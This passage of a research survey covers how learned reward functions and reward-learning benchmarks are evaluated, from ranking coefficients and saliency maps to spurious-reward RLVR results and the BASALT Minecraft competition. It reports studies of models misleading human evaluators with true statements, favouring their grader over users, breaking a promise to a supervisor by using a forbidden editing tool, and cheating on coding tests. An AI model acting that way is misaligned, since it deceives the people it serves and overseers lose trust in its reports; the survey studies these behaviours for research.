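Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the learned reward rose, so the decline in the original set-up also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

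They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has shown how much it mattered. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often can't check a whole text either. That is true of some human feedback, but the paper did not mention the restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

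The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It is better evidence about approval as a metric, because the human evaluators accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers even though they had the full passage.

Researchers can instead let people act on what an assistant tells them and score the outcome. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did this with a marketplace task. After RLHF, paltering (misleading people with true statements) harmed people's decisions nearly twice as much as before and became the most harmful tactic studied. Checking each statement's accuracy would miss this harm. But the method only works when researchers can tell which decisions were good, so it needs at least a partial true reward.

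### Agreement with a stakeholder's ranking

People can also judge a reward function before anyone trains a policy on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a stakeholder, such as an expert in the task, to rank some trajectories. They then rank the same trajectories by their return under the reward function and compare the two rankings. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

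$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the stakeholder's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1.

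In their example, a car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The stakeholder also ranks a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

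If the return for staying parked is changed to 11, the reward function ranks the gamble below staying parked, as the stakeholder does, but also ranks staying parked above a safe trip. The coefficient is again 0.67. The car drives even when it has a 10% chance of crashing under the first reward function, and never leaves the parking space under the second. Like ranking accuracy, the coefficient counts disagreements but doesn't measure how bad their consequences would be.

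Some harmless changes to the reward, such as rescaling, don't affect the coefficient. Potential shaping is also harmless and doesn't affect it as long as the trajectories in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. In the two-building example, the stakeholder should therefore only compare routes in the same building. The spread posterior's average reward scores 1 on the three pairs from building one, −1 on the single pair from building two, and 0.5 on all four together.

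Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on a small gridworld in which an agent has to eat but can do so only when it isn't thirsty. They saw two reward functions at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

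This study used a formula in place of an expert, ranking the trajectories by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger. It used the same measure to decide which policies were better. The study shows that the coefficient is useful when the ranking is right, but it doesn't test whether a real expert would rank the trajectories correctly. An expert who mistakes a convincing wrong answer for a right one would also rank it too highly.

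### Ranking policies automatically

Ranking many behaviours takes work, and with only a few easy comparisons, good and mediocre rewards can get the same score. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, generate a longer ranking from ordinary comparisons. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient works as follows:

1. Treat the preferred trajectories as demonstrations by an expert, and use them to estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert take over.
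2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Repeatedly shift the policy towards actions with a higher $Q^E$, and save some of the policies along the way.
4. Calculate each saved policy's average return under the candidate reward, and compare the resulting ranking with the order in which the policies were produced.

The third step uses the update

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q^E(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

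where a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger change. The final score is the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between positions in the two rankings, averaged over starting states. Nobody has to rank the policies, because later ones are supposed to be better.

The method assumes that every preferred trajectory comes from one policy that is optimal under the true reward, and that every rejected one comes from a single worse policy. This is reasonable if the data compares an expert with a novice. Ordinary preference data doesn't fit this assumption, because a preferred trajectory can be merely the better of two bad ones, and the same trajectory can be preferred in one comparison and rejected in another.

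Wang and colleagues also present a proof that each update increases the true return. The result can't hold in general, because $Q^E$ assumes that the expert takes over after the action. Suppose a safe route is worth 5, and a cliff path is worth 10 if walked carefully and −10 if not. The expert takes the cliff path carefully. The first policy picks each route half the time and is careful on the cliff path 1% of the time, so its average return is −2.4. After one update with $\alpha = 10$, it takes the cliff path 62% of the time but is careful there only 7% of the time. Its average return falls to −3.5, although the method ranks the updated policy higher.

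In the paper's experiments the policies did improve consistently. These are the scores that the two coefficients gave five rewards written by the researchers:

| Reward | Gridworld, trajectory coefficient | Gridworld, policy coefficient | HalfCheetah, trajectory coefficient | HalfCheetah, policy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward, shaped | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
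| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The policy coefficient separates the rewards much better. But the comparison computed the trajectory coefficient only on trajectories from an expert and one half-trained policy, so any reward that favours the expert gets a perfect score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking varied behaviours, which might have revealed the second goal. Also, a lower score for the small bonus is an improvement only if the bonus changes what a trained agent does.

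As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a high score is evidence of a good reward only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover. The saved policies lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, but a policy that exploits the reward may behave quite differently from both.

### Inspecting the reward function

Another option is to look at what the reward function responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect the output. For small gridworld images, they calculated how much the reward would change with each pixel. For Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how the reward changed. They then tested their guesses with hand-made counterfactual inputs, which may never occur in normal play.

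In one gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward depended on where the goal was before the move, but a saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. The researchers guessed that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent that reaches the goal covers it. In their tests, the learned reward was close to 1 when they removed the goal from the image, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they showed two goals with the agent on one of them.

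Despite this fault, policies trained on this reward still did well, even in a new version with two goals, where covering one goal slightly raised the learned reward. But an agent would fail if the environment contained an object that made the goals disappear, because it would go to that object instead.

In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the learned reward became much noisier. A policy trained on it then earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did no worse relative to the true one without the display.

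Saliency maps treat every change in the output as equally important, including harmless ones such as rescaling. Inspection can reveal an unexpected dependence, but researchers still have to work out whether it affects behaviour.

For language models, a more direct kind of inspection is to check the reasons that a generative reward model writes, as Lai and colleagues did. Researchers also inspect the policy with probes, small classifiers that take its internal activations as input. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a probing method that detects flawed programs almost perfectly when a model has been deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

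### Good behaviour for different reasons

Even if a policy behaves well in every test, the tests don't show why. The agent may be doing what its users want, or it may be doing whatever it expects to earn a high score. Its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the score rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses a style that its grader prefers, and $p_2$ how often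 the second copy uses that style when its users prefer it, the gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. The documents have to describe both preferences. If they described only the grader's, a model that tries to serve users might assume that users share it. Putting the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because models can recognise that they are being tested. In one such case, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that.

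The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing side was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew only because later checkpoints learned more from the documents.

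They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The model broke its promise this often:

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
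|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if the evaluation covers only the second row. A policy like this can have low regret and high human approval in every evaluation that appears to reward honesty, and still break its promises when it expects a different grader. Improving the reward model would not reveal this. Training against broken promises might not fix it either, if the policy learns only which situations reward honesty.

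The method gave the right answer in most tests on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. A stronger check used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice in short Python tasks, this model favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

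The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, so they don't show how common the pattern is or how the released model behaves. Training on the documents could also change a model in unintended ways, and more capable models may recognise that the beliefs are invented. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be following its grader, or the documents may not have had the intended effect.

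## How benchmarks and tuning have shaped the published methods

Researchers decide which reward learning methods to publish and build on largely by how well the methods do on shared benchmarks. If an agent can score well on a benchmark without a good reward, the benchmark can't show which methods learn good rewards, and it may favour some methods for reasons unrelated to reward quality. Researchers have documented some of these effects, but others are plausible but unmeasured, and a few are conjecture.

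### Tasks that need no learned reward

A simple control for a reward learning experiment is to train policies without learning a reward. Shin and colleagues tried this on 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of recorded behaviour for training policies offline, meaning without further contact with the environment. They replaced every recorded reward with either zero or the data set's average reward, then trained policies as usual.

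These are three of the results, averaged over three runs with AWR as the training algorithm. In the last two columns, training on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The last column gives the range over five ways of choosing comparisons.

| Task | Return, true reward | Return, constant reward | Constant reward, scaled | Rewards learned from comparisons, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
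| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 97 | 94 to 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 104 | 89 to 94 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104 | 57 | 13 | 61 to 94 |

On Hopper-medium, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the constant reward beat all five learned rewards. Yet a paper could truthfully report that its learned reward recovers 90% of the true reward's performance there, and readers would take this as a success. Learning from comparisons clearly helped only in the maze.

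AWR copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight, and AWR imitates the recordings. The "medium" recordings show fairly competent running and hopping, so imitation works well. In the maze recordings, the ball heads for random targets, so imitating them doesn't take it to the one target it has to reach.

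Shin and colleagues kept a task for their later experiments if useless rewards lowered performance enough. They measured the loss as

$$\frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\ 0\big)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}$$

where each $J$ is the true return of a policy trained on that reward, or of a random policy. With a threshold of 20%, they kept five tasks: two mazes, the traffic task, a kitchen task, and HalfCheetah with recordings of random movement. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In an earlier workshop paper, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, set it at 25%, which the HalfCheetah task would fail with its loss of 20.0%.

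They also conclude that expert recordings make a reward unnecessary, but the AWR results support this only weakly. AWR trained with true rewards scored just 468 on the expert HalfCheetah recordings, compared with 4,096 on the medium ones, so the constant reward matched a policy that had learned the task badly.

The test shows a fault in the benchmark. This fault has plausibly helped weak methods get published, but confirming that would require rerunning published comparisons with a constant reward as a baseline.

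### How episode endings reveal the goal

An agent can also learn what to do from a constant reward. In Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls. If every step earns the same positive reward, an agent that falls misses all its later rewards, so it learns to stay upright. The average reward in the Hopper recordings is positive because it includes a bonus for not falling. Replacing every reward with this average led to higher returns than replacing them with zero on all five Hopper data sets. In HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, neither replacement was consistently better.

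Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this effect in adversarial imitation learning. In GAIL, the best-known method of this type, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that an action came from the expert, and the agent usually gets the reward

$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

This reward is never negative, and most implementations implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained, with an output of 0.5 for every action, so each step earned about 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a true return of about 1,000 on Hopper, a third of the expert's. This was higher than the return of an agent that copied the expert's demonstrations directly.

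The same formula fails on tasks where the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A discriminator trained to tell the two apart gives rewards of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0 for going back, and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, so an agent trained on these rewards learns to delay finishing. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an agent trained with this formula failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

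The alternative reward $\log D(s,a)$ is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues report that this version is common for tasks with a penalty per step, while $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ has worked well for tasks with a survival bonus. Choosing the formula to suit the benchmark task gives the method information about the true reward that it was supposed to get from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by adding a state that represents the end of the episode and learning its reward like that of any other state.

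*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two tests in which the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. The reward for each step is 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the opposite. A benchmark with only one kind of task would therefore rank these implementations by a detail unrelated to how well they learn from demonstrations.

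An implementation of Christiano and colleagues' comparison-based method scored anywhere from random to expert level on these two tests. Every step has the same reward and the method compared clips of equal length, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept whatever reward its network started with, which was sometimes good enough for a perfect score.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

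Language models have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no learned reward model. Researchers still judge a new reward signal by whether test scores rise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what that shows in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained ten language models with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from a starting score of 49.4%:

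| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Among other model families, OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and wrong or random rewards generally failed to improve Llama models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, the weaker signals changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

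Shao and colleagues then retested two published methods, one that trains on the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single labelled example. Both improved Qwen models, but with few exceptions they failed to improve other families. Whether a published method appears to work can therefore depend on the test model. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and more of those results could plausibly depend on the model too.

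### Why random rewards might help

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

However, if answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points. Even using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or something else contributed.

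In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen such a habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, has a clipping rule that stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% gets no further reinforcement above 2.4%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. The rule therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which can favour the model's existing habits.

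Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero.

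Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence against the first explanation, because a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations.

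They also found that part of the apparent gain comes from a low starting score. The Qwen base models do much worse on questions in the official chat format. Much of the improvement during training came from the models getting used to this format, which raised the score towards what the untrained models could already achieve without it.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small gain on a benchmark without such signs. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had learned to set out its answers better. Layout can affect scores considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that the way a program extracts the final answer can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

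*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both main explanations. It argues that clipping provides no useful learning signal and only affects how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that contamination can't account for the gains, because random rewards help stronger models more, and a weaker, possibly contaminated Qwen-Math model did not improve as much. On any of these accounts, a 20-point rise on MATH-500 is not evidence that the reward contained information about which answers were right.

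### Tuning on the hidden reward

In reward learning experiments, the researcher can usually see the true reward even though the learner can't. The researcher can therefore try several learning rates, clip lengths or training algorithms and keep whichever gives the highest true return. Someone teaching a robot a new task can't do this. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser of the BASALT competition described below, argues that such tuning may lead researchers to overestimate these methods. He compares this to choosing a language model's prompt using a large data set, then overestimating how well the model learns from a few examples.

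The overestimate could have two parts, one of which is luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and true returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Trying each setting once and reporting the best result adds about 19 points on average. With five settings it adds about 12, so the more heavily tuned method would look 7 points better only because more of its settings were tried. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this part.

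Rerunning a tuned method with new seeds removes only part of the advantage it gained from tuning. Some settings really are better for a given task, but the researcher found them using information that a user wouldn't have. Shin and colleagues, for example, used AWR for their main results because they had found that it worked across their tasks. Their query rules ranked differently with CQL.

Researchers have reported their own tuning on the true reward, as Lee and colleagues did for B-Pref. How much this inflates published results is conjecture, because Shah argues that it does but doesn't measure the effect. An experiment could measure it by tuning the same methods twice, once on the true reward and once using only feedback that a user could provide, and comparing the final returns.

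Freire and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using default settings. That creates a different bias, since the defaults may suit some algorithms better than others.

### Simulated users, metrics and leaderboards

A simulated user that answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula favours methods that assume the formula, because their model of the human is then exactly right. A method designed to cope with forgetful or inconsistent people gains nothing from that ability here, and its extra flexibility may make it less accurate. If researchers keep the methods that win such tests, the field could drift towards methods that suit the simulator.

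The B-Pref benchmark supports the first step of this argument, since methods that did well with a perfect teacher did not always do well with an error-prone one. The drift itself is conjecture. Testing it would require ranking a large set of published methods under several kinds of simulated user and with real people.

The influence of metrics is similarly hard to establish. As papers on query selection adopted new acquisition functions, they also changed their measure of success from the weight cosine to path error and regret. Each metric may have favoured the method it was used with, or researchers may have realised which quantity mattered and changed both the metric and the acquisition function. Wilde and Alonso-Mora showed that the cosine can rank rewards wrongly, but they did not measure how common the problem is in published work. The cosine has plausibly made some methods look better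 than they are, but nobody knows how many.

Developers can also tune reward models to a leaderboard such as RewardBench, choosing data and settings that raise the score whether or not the resulting model trains better policies. In Frick and colleagues' study, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with people's ratings of the trained policies. Such tuning is a plausible cause, but the study can't establish it because it included only nine reward models and no record of how developers chose data and settings.

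Wu and colleagues' results on MATH-500 document a different route, in which a test ends up in the training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, because benchmark problems and their solutions are on public websites and developers collect web pages for training on a huge scale.

### BASALT and tasks without a true reward

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a benchmark meant to avoid several of these problems. They objected that standard reinforcement learning environments often reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents that only seek novelty tend to score highly even though they never receive the game's reward.

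They chose the video game Minecraft because players pursue many different goals in it, so the environment alone doesn't reveal what the agent should do. The competition had four tasks, each described in a paragraph of English:

- Find a cave.
- Create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. (Throwing a snowball counts as taking the picture.)
- Build an animal pen next to a village house and lure in a pair of animals.
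- Build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

Participants could use almost any method, including a reward function they wrote themselves, but couldn't extract hidden information from the simulator. Human raters watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into scores. Rating a submission cost about $100, so the organisers planned to use paid raters only once, at the end. This made it very hard to tune an agent on the final score.

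BASALT replaces the true reward with raters' approval, and its organisers acknowledged that raters might overlook things that matter. They did not consider this a major problem for the competition, because participants were supposed to optimise for the raters' judgments. The proposal also suggested that participants test their ideas quickly on related Minecraft tasks with known rewards, using comparisons simulated with the Bradley–Terry formula. These simulated comparisons had no part in the final evaluation, but they could still influence which methods participants developed.

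### What won the competition

These are the final scores of the top three teams and of a baseline that imitated human demonstrations, as reported by Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
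| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won almost entirely because of the waterfalls its agent made. The agent combined hand-written behaviours with a navigation policy learned from demonstrations and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The other two teams' agents learned from demonstrations. None of the three teams submitted an agent trained on people's comparisons, which had been the standard feedback in much of the simulated work.

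NotYourRL tried a comparison-based reward model. It predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. For lack of time, the team had labelled the clips with a program that always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random policy's, and later clips above earlier ones. A reward model can predict such labels by recognising who is playing, without learning what makes a good waterfall. Human comparisons might have worked better.

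The competition also showed how much researchers rely on a true reward. About 300 people registered and made 271 submissions, while a related Minecraft competition with a known reward function had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. The organisers suspect that the numbers were lower partly because it was hard to tell whether a change had improved an agent. A public leaderboard based on volunteers' comparisons was meant to help, but it had too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

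The final ranking was uncertain too. It took thousands of comparisons, and the organisers think the order of the top three might change if they repeated the evaluation. Scores also depend on which agents take part, so it is hard to compare them between years.

### After the first competition

The 2022 competition kept the same kind of tasks but supplied models already trained on Minecraft. The organisers expected most teams to fine-tune these models, according to the conference's description, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) then turned the competition into a lasting benchmark with *BEDD*, a data set of nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons between agents. After two years of competitions, the best agent scored 0.73 on BEDD's normalised scale, compared with 2.43 and 2.17 for two human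 players. The imitation baseline scored −0.32 and a random agent −1.35.

The human comparisons in BASALT took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. Researchers can now compare a new agent with recordings of 17 existing players and agents without repeating all of this work. Because human judgment takes so much time, Milani and colleagues also brought back some of the shortcuts that BASALT was meant to avoid. They added a task with a reward function, making a diamond shovel, so that researchers could test ideas quickly, and they encouraged work on automated evaluation. They suggest tracking simple statistics during training, such as how much an agent moves or how many blocks it places, but warn against optimising these directly because agents can easily exploit them.

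### What simulated tests are good for

Human judges can tell which agent built a better house, but they often can't say why the other failed. The cause might be the feedback, the reward model or the policy training. Researchers can separate these causes in small simulated tasks, where they know the right answer and can change one thing at a time. Freire and colleagues could run every algorithm they tested 15 times per task, which would be very expensive with human raters.

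One of their tasks confirmed a known theoretical flaw in an early version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator could have chosen. In this task, the agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to a penalty of 100 half the time. The early version performed poorly, and a later version that handles chance correctly did well.

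Another task exposed a fault in an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. To earn any reward, the agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, so choosing at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Algorithms that learned from demonstrations did well, but the comparison-based one often failed. Freire and colleagues attribute this to its policy avoiding unfamiliar states whose predicted reward happens to be low. Those states then rarely appear in the clips for comparison, so the reward model gets little feedback that could correct its predictions.

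Three remedies were tried. Training the policy more slowly helped a little. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour helped on this task but did badly on two others, probably because the agent explored too much. Taking a random action 10% of the time while recording clips gave the most stable results, and its returns on every task were about as good as the original's or much better.

Researchers also needed simulated benchmarks to find these benchmarks' faults, because the tests with a constant reward and an untrained discriminator both require a true reward to score the resulting policy. Adding a constant reward to an existing comparison takes only a few extra training runs per task and no human labels. For language models, the equivalent controls are training with a random reward and repeating the experiment on a second model family.
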